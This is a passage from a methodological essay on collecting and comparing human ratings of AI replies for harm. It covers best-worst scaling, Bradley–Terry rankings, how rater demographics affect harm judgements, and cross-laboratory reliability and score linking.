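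Van Miltenburg and colleagues think both their study and the original may have been too small. Careless reading could also have contributed. Each report was more than ten sentences long, and some workers typed "5" or "19" when the only valid answers were A and B. Raters who compare outputs don't have to interpret a number, but they still have to read both texts.

Other formats can also be more reliable than best-worst scaling. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a 2019 study of chatbot replies in which raters judged coherence and readability more reliably with magnitude estimation, where they choose their own numbers in proportion to a reference item. A 2022 repeat of the study found the same.

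### When every reply is harmful

A best-worst score depends on the other items in the study. Suppose the laboratory replaces the herbal remedy and the pasta recipe with two recipes for poison. The same rater now ranks the antidepressant reply fourth out of five, and its score falls from 0.25 to −0.25, although she finds it as harmful as before. Even if all five replies were dangerous, the least dangerous would still score −1, so a developer can't use these scores to decide which replies to block.

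Marketing researchers have the same problem when they want to know which products people would buy. In *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling*, Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers (2021) asked people which of three organisations they were most and least likely to donate to, then tested several extra questions about whether the organisations were acceptable at all. On average, people were willing to donate to only two of the nine organisations, but people in a second study were willing to adopt all nine environmental habits, such as using a reusable shopping bag. The best-worst scores could not have shown this difference because they were centred on zero in both studies.

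People answered most consistently when the extra question concerned only the middle item, which they had judged neither best nor worst. A laboratory could ask whether the middle reply is safe enough to show to a user. Raters would again differ in where they set the threshold, but only for one threshold instead of four.

### How votes become a ranking

Developers often use comparisons to rank whole systems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A common way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength:

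P(A beats B) = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, the model predicts that A will win 75% of their comparisons. Researchers choose the strengths that best predict all the votes. They can then rank two systems that raters never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons through other systems links them.

The model gives each system a single score, but a system can be better at some tasks than others. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of health prompts. A wins 55% of votes if half the prompts are about coding and the rest are about health, but only 46% if a fifth are about coding. Changing the mix of prompts therefore reverses the ranking, even though the systems and the voters' opinions stay the same.

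The order can also depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose A gets 60% of the votes against B, B gets 60% against C, and C gets 60% against A. If all pairs are compared equally often, the model gives them equal strengths. But A comes first if most votes are between A and B, and last if most are between A and C.

The choice of opponent also affects how much voters agree. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of AI replies in conversations about dementia care. Kappa was 0.52 overall but 0.78 against an easier opponent. A team could therefore report high agreement by comparing its system with a much worse one.

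Agreement also depends on the treatment of ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support by AI, cites 2023 figures in which people agreed on about 63% of votes when ties counted as an answer and 81% when researchers left ties out. Without ties, people would agree 50% of the time by chance if each reply were equally likely to win, so 81% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.62.

New human judges don't always confirm a ranking that earlier judges produced. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compared a language model's scores for texts with scores that other researchers had built from human comparisons. Four new people judged pairs that the two methods ordered differently, without knowing which method had favoured which text. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the language model in all but one case. Because they judged only disputed pairs, this doesn't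 show how often the original scores were wrong.

### Which format suits a norm?

Best-worst scaling suits norms for short items when users mainly need to rank them. *Taboo language across the globe*, a study by many laboratories, used it to measure how offensive people find individual words. But if laboratories use different word lists, their scores can't show whether one list is more offensive overall.

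Ratings are usually more practical than comparisons for norms of AI replies, because developers need to know whether a reply is acceptable, and raters would have to read several long texts for each comparison. Ratings also make it easier to add new replies later, since raters can score them without seeing the old ones again, although the mix of items can still influence their answers. With best-worst scaling, a laboratory has to compare new replies with old ones to place them on the same scale.

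Comparisons and ratings can both hide disagreement if a laboratory publishes only one number per reply. A reply gets a best-worst score of 0 if nobody picks it, but also if half the raters call it the most harmful and half the least. The counts of each choice would distinguish the two cases, just as individual ratings show whether an average of 3 comes from agreement or from a split between high and low ratings.

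A laboratory can also combine the formats by rating every reply and then comparing only those with nearly equal average ratings. This would be most useful at the ends of the scale, where many replies get a 1 or a 5 and the ratings can't rank them.

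## How much do ratings depend on who the raters are?

Norms also depend on the rater pool. Suppose that a laboratory asks crowd workers and nurses to rate four replies for harm from 1 to 5, and consider two sets of averages that the nurses might give:

| Reply | Crowd workers | Nurses, first case | Nurses, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal remedy for a cold | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rude joke | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
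| Antidepressant reply | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Racist insult | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

In the first case, the nurses are harsher by 0.5 on every item, so a constant can correct the difference. In the second case, they rate the medical replies as more harmful than the crowd workers do, and the joke and the insult as less harmful, so no constant can correct the difference. Both groups average 2.5 in the second case, so comparing overall averages would miss the disagreement.

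### Harm ratings from a hundred people

*PluriHarms* gives detailed figures on how much harm ratings depend on raters' backgrounds. The team took 5,692 requests from a safety benchmark and had a language model rewrite each at 11 levels of harm. From these 62,612 prompts they selected 150, most of them borderline. They recruited 108 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded 8 who failed attention checks.

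Each of the remaining 100 people rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about how to traffic children across borders. Raters saw only the prompts and had to imagine that an assistant answered each one helpfully and accurately.

The team then tested how well different kinds of information predicted the ratings:

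| Information in the model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and the interactions between those traits | 6.9% |

The interactions in the last row are between two traits of the same person. For example, education strengthened the influence of a prosocial outlook. A person's traits don't change from prompt to prompt, so the 2.3% and the 6.9% can only reflect differences in severity, as in the nurses' first case.

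Evidence on the second case has to come from interactions between traits and prompts. The team found several, but they were small. White, straight and liberal raters gave slightly more weight to harm to children, with coefficients of 0.032 to 0.034. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an interaction of this size changes the rating by about one point when the trait and the prompt feature both rise by one standard deviation. A model with prompt features, traits and their interactions explained about 30% of the variance, little more than prompt features alone did.

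Even the 6.9% may be too high, because that model used 24 predictors to explain differences between only 100 people. On average, 24 meaningless predictors would explain about a quarter of those differences. If severity makes up 20% of the variance in ratings, chance alone could produce about 5%.

Even when group membership explains only a small share of the variance in ratings, it can matter a great deal for particular items, because that share is an average over all of them. Suppose two equally large groups agree on 140 of the 150 prompts and differ by 40 points on the other ten. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 30, group membership explains only 3% of the variance, even in a model that allows the groups to differ by prompt. If the model only allows one group to be harsher by the same amount on every prompt, the figure falls to 0.2%. A developer who blocks anything rated above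 50 could still easily make opposite decisions about those ten prompts, depending on which group rated them.

Raters also differed in ways that their listed traits didn't capture. Given a hundred of one person's ratings, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when it was given everyone's average ratings instead. Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how the person uses the scale, but it still shows that individual differences carry over from one prompt to another.

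A sample of 100 people online can't represent most of the groups a developer might care about. All of these raters lived in the US and worked in English. Most were White, so the analysis put everyone else into a single category and can't show whether, say, Black and Asian raters differed. If ten of the 100 raters belong to a group, their average for one prompt has a standard error of about 9.5 points. The sample also leaves out people who don't take online surveys, some of whom may be especially vulnerable to bad advice from a chatbot.

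### Agreement within and between groups

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited raters specifically to compare groups. In the DICES-350 part of the dataset, 123 people in the US judged the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations in which other people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about problems such as dangerous content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe.

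The team removed 19 raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave the same answer throughout, which left 104. Because all 104 rated every conversation, other researchers can draw smaller samples from the data to test how many raters a study needs.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used these ratings to compare agreement within and between groups. It measured agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between groups with cross-replication reliability, a version of alpha that pairs each rater with someone outside the group. Another team had introduced cross-replication reliability in 2021 for a study that it repeated in three cities. Dividing within-group agreement by between-group agreement gives a ratio above 1 if people agree more with their own group than with others.

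To find out which ratios could be due to chance, the team repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the results. These are some of them:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14* |
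| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26* |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75* |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54* |

(An asterisk marks a ratio that differs from chance at the 5% level.)

Neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own. White men agreed unusually often with one another, while White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with other White women. Because these differences offset each other, White raters as a whole did not stand out. A laboratory that balanced its rater pool by ethnicity alone could still get different results depending on how many White men it recruited.

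These results come from very few people, including only nine White men and nine Asian women. The team also tested many combinations, and after correction for the number of tests, only one ratio in the table, the one for White men, remained significant.

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the agreement among White men to their strong tendency to call conversations safe. White men called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often for all raters. This looks more like a difference in how severely they judged the conversations than in how they ranked them, though agreement coefficients can't separate the two.

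Every number in the two agreement columns is also low. Two White men chosen at random agreed only slightly more than a White man and someone from another group. Knowing a rater's group therefore helps little in predicting their answer about a particular conversation.

### Offensiveness across 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of cultures in *D3CODE*, but used social media comments rather than AI outputs. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate 4,554 English comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated about 40 comments, and each comment received ratings from at least three people in every region.

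Whether most raters call a comment offensive can depend on their region. Most raters from Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment complaining about transgender athletes offensive, but most raters from the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not.

Such examples are weak evidence of cultural differences, because a regional majority may consist of two people out of three. If every person in the world had a 50% chance of calling a given comment offensive, the majorities in eight regions with three raters each would split four against four about 27% of the time. Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about, so we should expect many such splits even without regional differences.

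The comparison of agreement within and between regions is more convincing because it combines thousands of comments. In six of the eight regions, raters agreed significantly more with people from their own region than with others. The ratio of within-region to between-region agreement was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36, and in North America, at 1.31. It was close to 1 in the Indian and Chinese cultural spheres.

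Some of the differences may have more to do with language than with values. All the comments were in English, and raters could say they didn't understand one. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave that answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural sphere. Native speakers are unlikely to have understood less, so people elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead. Guessing would lower agreement and could easily look like a difference of opinion.

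Davani and colleagues also asked raters about their moral values and sorted them into six groups by their answers. The ratio was 1.46 in one group, higher than in any region, but below 1 in two others. So shared values sometimes matter more than a shared region, but grouping raters by values doesn't reliably produce groups that agree.

### Preferences for AI replies

More recent studies have compared what different populations want from AI replies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose the best of four replies to each. The team had prepared three of the replies to express different values. One might reflect religious tradition, another reason and social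 change, and the third something in between.

People's choices varied widely in every country. Most clustered around the balanced replies, but many people consistently leaned one way or the other. A separate norm for each country would therefore hide a lot of disagreement. Some of the spread is due to chance, because only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions of values that the team analysed, which left about seven choices per dimension.

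The study also found that the choice of items can hide differences between people. When a language model wrote four replies to a prompt in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across 21 models. Asking the model for replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Raters who see four similar replies cannot show that their values differ, so two laboratories in different countries could get matching ratings mainly because neither included replies that their raters would disagree about.

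Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In most such datasets, only one person judges each prompt, so nobody can tell how much people disagree about it. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared groups within the US and the UK. In the project, called HUMAINE, 23,404 people chatted with two unnamed AI models at once about a topic of their choice and then said which they preferred. Because people compared the models, differences in how harshly groups rate can't explain why two groups rank the models differently.

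Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of this movement must be chance, since many lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But chance doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics. There were only three age groups, and larger groups should give steadier ranks.

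A more serious difficulty is that people chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about films, the models could change places even if everyone judged replies by the same standards. A laboratory could check this by showing the same conversations to people of different ages. (Petrova and colleagues work at Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.)

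The study gives much less information about harm. People called it a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked for an overall winner. Ordinary conversations rarely give a chatbot a chance to say anything dangerous.

Even large studies can have little data on small groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses a later release of HUMAINE with about 174,000 votes. One ethnic group cast 1,392 votes on the 15 models it covers, or about 13 for each pair of models.

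### Crowd workers, contractors and experts

Laboratories can also choose raters by training or profession. In DICES-350, a trust and safety expert labelled every conversation and five other experts checked the label. The checked label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. Only the experts called 30% of all conversations unsafe, and only the crowd called another 4% unsafe.

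The disagreement is so one-sided that most of it could come from the experts being stricter. A laboratory might bring the two groups closer by counting a conversation as unsafe when a third of the crowd says so, instead of half. This would work only if the conversations that the experts called unsafe had received more unsafe votes from the crowd than the others. It also would not reduce the 4%, because a lower threshold can only add to the conversations that the crowd labels unsafe.

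These experts worked for the company and wrote guidelines for other raters, so their expertise was in its policy. A pharmacist would know more about whether the antidepressant reply gives a safe way to reduce the dose.

Specialist knowledge helps most when a question has a factual answer. The medical students who checked scientific definitions agreed more about whether there was an error than about how serious it was. The three psychiatrists who rated AI replies disagreed even though they shared a rubric. Nurses or doctors may therefore be best at identifying dangerous advice, but a laboratory can't assume that one group of three will give the same score as another.

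There is less evidence on trained contractors. OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions reports that the contractors who produced its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time on which output was better. They had passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers. A second group from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the test, agreed about 77% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants reports that its researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time. The companies used different tasks and outputs, so we can't attribute the difference between their results to training.

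Zhang and colleagues had members of the public and trained, paid raters do different tasks, so their study also doesn't show how training affects ratings. A laboratory could find out by giving the same replies to untrained crowd workers, trained contractors and specialists, and having some people in each group rate the replies twice.

### Should disagreement count as error?

Researchers disagree about what to do when trained, attentive raters give different answers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Under the prescriptive approach, raters learn a rule and apply it regardless of their own views, so disagreement means someone made a mistake or the rule is unclear. Under the descriptive approach, raters give their own views, and disagreement is part of the result.

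A prescriptive laboratory might tell raters to give any advice on stopping a prescription drug at least a 4 if it doesn't mention a doctor. The antidepressant reply mentions one, so a rater who gives it a 4 under this rule has misapplied it. A descriptive laboratory would accept and record the 4.

The best argument for the prescriptive approach is that a developer has to make decisions. A filter either blocks a reply or lets it through, and it should treat similar replies the same way. If the developer publishes its rule, users can check whether a decision followed it and argue for changing it, which they can't do if the decision depended on which five people happened to rate the reply. A rule can also include knowledge that most raters lack, such as which drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. And it can protect a small group from the majority by covering a phrase that deeply offends 2% of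 people and means nothing to anyone else, even though their ratings would hardly affect the average.

However, a rule mostly shifts the disagreement from the raters to whoever writes the rule. The six pairs of researchers who wrote guidelines from the same definitions produced some conflicting rules. If raters apply a rule perfectly, their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but not that users would judge the same outputs harmful.

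The descriptive approach starts from the fact that harm has no single correct rating. If 30% of people find a reply harmful, labeling it "harmless" discards information about how people are likely to receive it. Keeping the individual ratings, rather than only a single label, also lets a developer later decide to block anything that a fifth of raters consider harmful, or look only at ratings from the people a reply concerns.

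This argument depends on the quality of the ratings, since some disagreement comes from people who misread the reply or didn't care. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't fully separate valuable disagreement from the results of poor training. Removing raters whose answers look suspicious is also risky, because someone who marks all 350 conversations safe may be clicking without reading or may sincerely think that words on a screen can't hurt anyone. Asking people to rate some items again would help, because careless raters should give less consistent answers than sincere ones, but it wouldn't catch someone who always clicks "safe" without reading.

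Descriptive ratings also don't show how a developer should handle a disagreement. Davani and colleagues warn that a group's tendency to find more content offensive doesn't by itself justify different moderation policies for that group.

One approach mostly measures whether a reply breaks a particular policy, and the other mostly measures how harmful people find it. Neither is better in general, but a laboratory has to choose before it collects ratings. The worst option is to give raters a vague instruction and then treat their disagreement as error, because they had no rule to misapply. D3CODE nearly mixes the two approaches, because half of its raters received a definition of "extremely offensive" and half used their own. But even the raters who received the definition had to decide for themselves what the middle of the scale meant.

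A laboratory can also divide a rating into parts. It might train raters to record whether a reply tells the user to stop a drug suddenly and whether it mentions a doctor, then ask how harmful they think the reply is. Errors in the first two answers would be easy to find, and disagreement about harm would be worth keeping in the data.

### One norm, several norms or a distribution

Under the prescriptive approach, one norm per reply is enough. The laboratory would publish the score that the rule gives, along with the rule, the training examples and how often trained raters give a different score. The choice of raters should then matter little. If nurses and crowd workers still differ after training, either the rule leaves too much to judgment or one group hasn't learned it. The norm is valid only while the rule is in force, so a developer that changes its policy on medical advice would need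 new scores for every medical reply.

A descriptive norm is always specific to a population. In the nurses' second case, crowd workers give the antidepressant reply 2.5 and nurses give it 3.5. A pool with 10% nurses would average 2.6, and one with 50% would average 3.0, even though the individual ratings are the same. Petrova and colleagues address this by weighting their groups to match census figures. If a laboratory publishes the average for each group, other researchers can apply weights for their own population. But weighting can't account for the views of people who weren't recruited, and when a small group is weighted heavily, a few unusual raters in it can have a large influence on the result.

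Separate norms for each population make sense when groups order the replies differently and each group is large enough to measure. If one group simply rates every reply lower by about the same amount, a single set of norms is enough, with a constant to adjust for that group. Language and country are natural ways to divide raters, because a developer can often tell which version of a product someone is using. Finer divisions quickly become impractical. The ethnic, gender and age categories in DICES-350 make 30 combinations, so 20 raters for each would mean 600 ratings per conversation.

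Low agreement within groups is another reason not to rely on group averages alone. Laboratories that want to describe people's views should also publish the share of raters who chose each point on the scale. Better still, they could release the individual ratings, with an anonymous identifier and some background information for each rater. Users could then calculate averages for the groups they care about, check whether one group's ratings differ from another's by a constant amount, and find replies that divide people within every group.

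Estimating a distribution of ratings takes more raters than estimating an average. With ten raters, the minimum for the shared prompts in Community Alignment, an estimate of a true 20% share has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Background information can also make raters identifiable, especially in a group of nine. A laboratory may have to merge some categories before releasing the data, even though this could hide a difference like the one found between White men and White women.

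## How can two laboratories check that their ratings agree and put them on one scale?

Two laboratories can compare their ratings directly if both have rated some of the same items. Usually they start by correlating their item averages. Suppose that both rate three replies for harm from 0 to 100:

| Reply | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Herbal remedy for a cold | 20 | 35 |
| Antidepressant reply | 50 | 65 |
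| Advice to stop taking insulin | 80 | 95 |

The correlation is 1, but B scores every reply 15 points higher. A developer who blocks replies rated above 60 would block one of the three replies under A's scores and two under B's. The laboratories therefore need a measure of agreement that also falls when one laboratory scores consistently higher than the other.

### Pairing raters from different laboratories

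Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extended Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between two laboratories. Their coefficient is still 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement), but each pair of ratings contains one from laboratory A and one from laboratory B. The observed disagreement is the average squared difference over pairs that rate the same item. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over all possible pairs, whatever the item.

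In the example, the laboratories always differ by 15 points on the same reply, so the observed disagreement is 15², or 225. Three ratings from A and three from B make nine possible pairs. Five of these have a squared difference of 225, three have 2,025 and one has 5,625, for an average of 1,425. The cross-replication reliability is therefore 1 − 225/1,425, or 0.84.

Like other agreement coefficients, this one depends on how much the items differ. If A had scored the replies 40, 50 and 60 and B had scored them 55, 65 and 75, the gap would still be 15 points, but the coefficient would be only 0.37.

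Real studies have several raters per item, and the coefficient then compares each of A's raters with each of B's. It describes single raters, so it is low whenever raters disagree within their own laboratory. To find out whether the laboratories differ from each other, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within each one:

normalised reliability = cross-replication reliability ÷ √(agreement within A × agreement within B)

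Suppose that agreement between raters is 0.2 within laboratory A and 0.45 within laboratory B. The square root of the product is 0.3, so we should expect agreement between raters from different laboratories to be at most about 0.3, even if the true item averages match perfectly. Agreement of 0.3 would give a normalised value of 1.

The normalised value can make a difference in level look smaller than it is. Suppose the three replies' true averages are the scores in the table, but single ratings also contain noise with a variance of 600, equal to the variance between the replies. Agreement within each laboratory is then 0.5, and the cross-replication reliability falls to 0.46. The normalised value is 0.91, higher than the 0.84 without noise, although B's true average for each reply is still 15 points higher. Laboratories that use thresholds should therefore also report the difference between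 their averages.

### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues tested their method on videos of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur marked which of 30 emotions they saw, or marked that they were unsure. The dataset has about 3.9 million judgements of 38,499 videos, with at most two raters per video in each city. The videos are not AI outputs, so we can't infer from the results how well ratings of harm would reproduce, but the results do show what we can learn from the coefficients.

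| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.02, 0.44 | 0.21 | 2.31 |

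Raters in Mexico City and Budapest hardly agreed about awe, either between the two cities or within each one. The normalised value of 0.69 suggests that raters in the two cities had fairly similar ideas about which videos showed awe, and that most of the disagreement came from how hard awe is to judge.

Contentment shows the opposite problem. Raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed reasonably well within their own city but not at all with each other. You couldn't detect this from either city's internal agreement. Kuala Lumpur and Budapest didn't agree about contentment either (−0.01), so Kuala Lumpur seems to be the exception. Kuala Lumpur also had the highest internal agreement of the three cities on every label, so a developer who chose a dataset on that basis would have picked the one that matched neither of the others on contentment.

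The value of 2.31 for shame is an artefact. Agreement within Mexico City was only 0.02, and dividing by the square root of a number so close to zero makes the result unreliable. Seven of the 93 normalised values in the study are above 1. A laboratory with very low internal agreement should fix its task or collect more ratings before it interprets the normalised value.

A laboratory can use this method without repeating a whole study. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters, such as medical experts or the researchers themselves, rate a random subset of the items, with at least two ratings per item. If crowd workers agree with one another much more than the trusted raters do, they may have colluded or followed instructions that oversimplify the task. If they agree much less, the instructions may be too vague, or the crowd may be more diverse than the trusted raters.

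Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, recommend repeating data collection as a routine check, because ratings can change over time as well as between groups. They tried this approach on nine text and video rating tasks that researchers had already repeated.

### When only the averages are available

Cross-replication reliability requires the individual ratings, which laboratories often don't publish. The quantified reproducibility assessment that Belz introduced in 2021 can work with published averages. It uses the coefficient of variation from the ReproNLP results:

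coefficient = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × standard deviation ÷ average

Here n is the number of studies, and the standard deviation has its own correction for small samples. With two studies, the coefficient is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average. Laboratories A and B average 50 and 65 for the three replies, so their coefficient is 15/57.5, or about 26%.

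This calculation needs a scale that starts at 0, so laboratories using a scale from 1 to 5 first subtract 1 from each rating. The harm ratings of 2.1 and 3.4 for the antidepressant reply become 1.1 and 2.4, which gives a coefficient of about 74%. But if the laboratories had asked how safe the reply was, with 5 as the safest, the same opinions would have produced ratings of 3.9 and 2.6 before the subtraction and a coefficient of about 58%. Coefficients for harm and safety are therefore hard to compare, even when raters disagree by the same number of points.

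The coefficient also says nothing about order. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, adds correlations between the studies' scores and the share of system pairs that stay in the same order. One example is a study of readers' reactions to news headlines, in which raters judged the outputs of three language models and another team repeated the experiment:

| Quality judged | Coefficient of variation | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
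|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 45% | −0.97 | 0 of 3 |
| Social and political acceptability | 10% | 0.58 | 2 of 3 |

The models' order for overall quality reversed completely. Averaging the two coefficients hides this reversal, because the result, about 28%, suggests a moderately successful repeat. Laboratories should therefore report the coefficient for each quality separately.

When two repeats of a study differ from each other, Belz recommends calculating the coefficient from all three sets of results (the original and both repeats) instead of treating the original as correct. The same applies to laboratories A and B, since neither has the true score.

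As with the neck ring, a laboratory needs a baseline. The ring's coefficient was 0.11% for two weighings on the pocket scales and 0.52% for four weighings on two different scales. Laboratory A could similarly repeat its study with new raters from the same pool before asking B to repeat it. If A's two studies differ by 20% and the studies in A and B differ by 26%, most of the difference between laboratories would probably have occurred even if A had done both studies.

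### Converting scores with reference items

If the laboratories rank outputs in the same order but one gives higher scores overall, they can convert scores from one scale to the other. This is called linking. The methods come from educational testing, where examiners need them when students take different versions of a test and one version is easier.

The laboratories first both rate a set of reference items. Linear linking then treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from their laboratory's average:

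score in B = average in B + (SD in B ÷ SD in A) × (score in A − average in A)

Suppose the reference items average 50 in A, with a standard deviation of 20, and 60 in B, with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 70 in A is one standard deviation above A's average, so it becomes 60 + 15, or 75, in B. The formula corrects for raters who score everything high and for raters who spread their scores less widely. If the standard deviations are equal, the formula adds a constant.

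The laboratories can now also compare items that only one of them has rated. Suppose A tests one chatbot, whose replies average 55 for harm, and B tests another, whose replies average 65. A's 55 becomes 63.75 on B's scale, so the chatbots differ by only 1.25 points, and the rest of the 10-point gap comes from how the laboratories rate.

Without reference items, researchers sometimes rescale each laboratory's scores to the same average. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) illustrates the problem using an exam held in February and August. If examiners set the average to 50 each time, a student gets a better score by taking the exam with weaker students. In the same way, if one laboratory rated a very dangerous chatbot and another rated a very safe one, both chatbots would average 50 for harm after rescaling.

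A laboratory that wants its scores to be interchangeable with B's should use linear linking rather than predict B's scores from A's. Linking converts a 70 in A to 75 in B, and converts 75 back to exactly 70. Predictions move towards the average, so predicting back doesn't recover the original score. If the reference items' scores correlate at 0.8, the best linear prediction for an item with 70 in A is 60 + 0.8 × 15, or 72, and predicting back from 72 gives about 63 in A.

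### What can distort the conversion

Noise in the averages can make the scales look different when they are the same. Suppose that the reference items' true averages have a standard deviation of 15 in both laboratories and that single ratings vary around them with a standard deviation of 30. If A has four raters per item and B has a hundred, the observed averages will have standard deviations of about 21 in A and 15 in B. The formula would then compress A's scores by more than a quarter, although the scales already match. Both laboratories need reliable averages, or they need to subtract the noise variance before calculating the standard deviations.

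Raters should also see the reference items mixed in with the new ones. *AlignNet* (2024), a study of speech quality ratings, describes earlier work in which the same synthetic voice recording averaged between 1.8 and 4.5 out of 5 in five experiments that differed only in the range of other recordings listeners heard. If B mixes the reference items with its own replies, those replies should influence the scores of both the reference items and the replies, and linking can correct for some of the effect. If B's raters score the reference items in a separate session, the conversion won't reflect the conditions in which they rated the new replies.

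A straight line can also convert scores to values outside the scale. In the example, a 100 in B converts to about 103 in A, and a 0 converts to −30. *HDR or SDR?* (2023), a study of video quality, used S-shaped curves instead. The researchers had people re-rate 27 videos from three older databases, then fitted a separate curve for each database on each of three televisions. Another option is equipercentile linking, which matches scores at the same percentile, according to a National Academies chapter on linking tests. A score higher than 90% of reference items in A would become the score higher than 90% of them in B.

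### When the laboratories order items differently

No conversion of this kind can repair a difference in order. Linear linking does little for the nurses' second case, in which they ordered the replies differently from the crowd workers:

| Reply | Crowd workers | Crowd workers, converted | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal remedy for a cold | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Rude joke | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Antidepressant reply | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
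| Racist insult | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The converted scores have the same average and standard deviation as the nurses' scores, but the typical error falls only from 0.79 to 0.71 points.

Linking with poorly chosen reference items can be worse than not linking at all. On average, nurses score the two medical replies 0.75 points higher than crowd workers do, and the joke and the insult 0.75 points lower. If all the reference items were medical, a laboratory might subtract 0.75 from every nurse's score. The nurses' rating of the insult would then fall from 3.0 to 2.25, further from the crowd workers' 4.0. Kolen advises making the common items a small version of the whole test, with the same mix of content. For AI outputs, this means reference items should cover the same topics and levels of harm as the replies whose ratings laboratories want to convert.

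Before laboratories put their ratings on one scale, they can test whether their raters order items the same way. They correlate their average ratings of the reference items, then divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to correct for noise. If the averages correlate at 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.85. A value well below 1 suggests that the raters order some items differently. But a high value is not enough to show that they agree, because a reference set with both pasta recipes and instructions for making poison would produce a high correlation even if raters disagreed about everything in between.

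The laboratories should therefore also calculate the conversion separately for each topic. Here, one topic would require adding 0.75 and the other subtracting 0.75, so no single conversion could work. Nurses and crowd workers agree on the order within each topic, so separate conversions might work if each topic had enough reference items.

Kolen also recommends checking the conversion by linking through two separate sets of common items (here, reference replies). If a score of 70 from laboratory A becomes 75 with one set and 76 with the other, the conversion is probably sound. If it becomes 68 and 82, the laboratories shouldn't publish converted scores until they know why.

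Even a perfect result on these tests doesn't show that both laboratories measured the same quality. Kolen stresses that equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content. If A asked how likely harm was and B asked how severe it would be, the reference items might happen to fall in the same order on both scales, but the conversion would not work for a new reply with a tiny risk of death.

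### Linking 23 sets of image ratings

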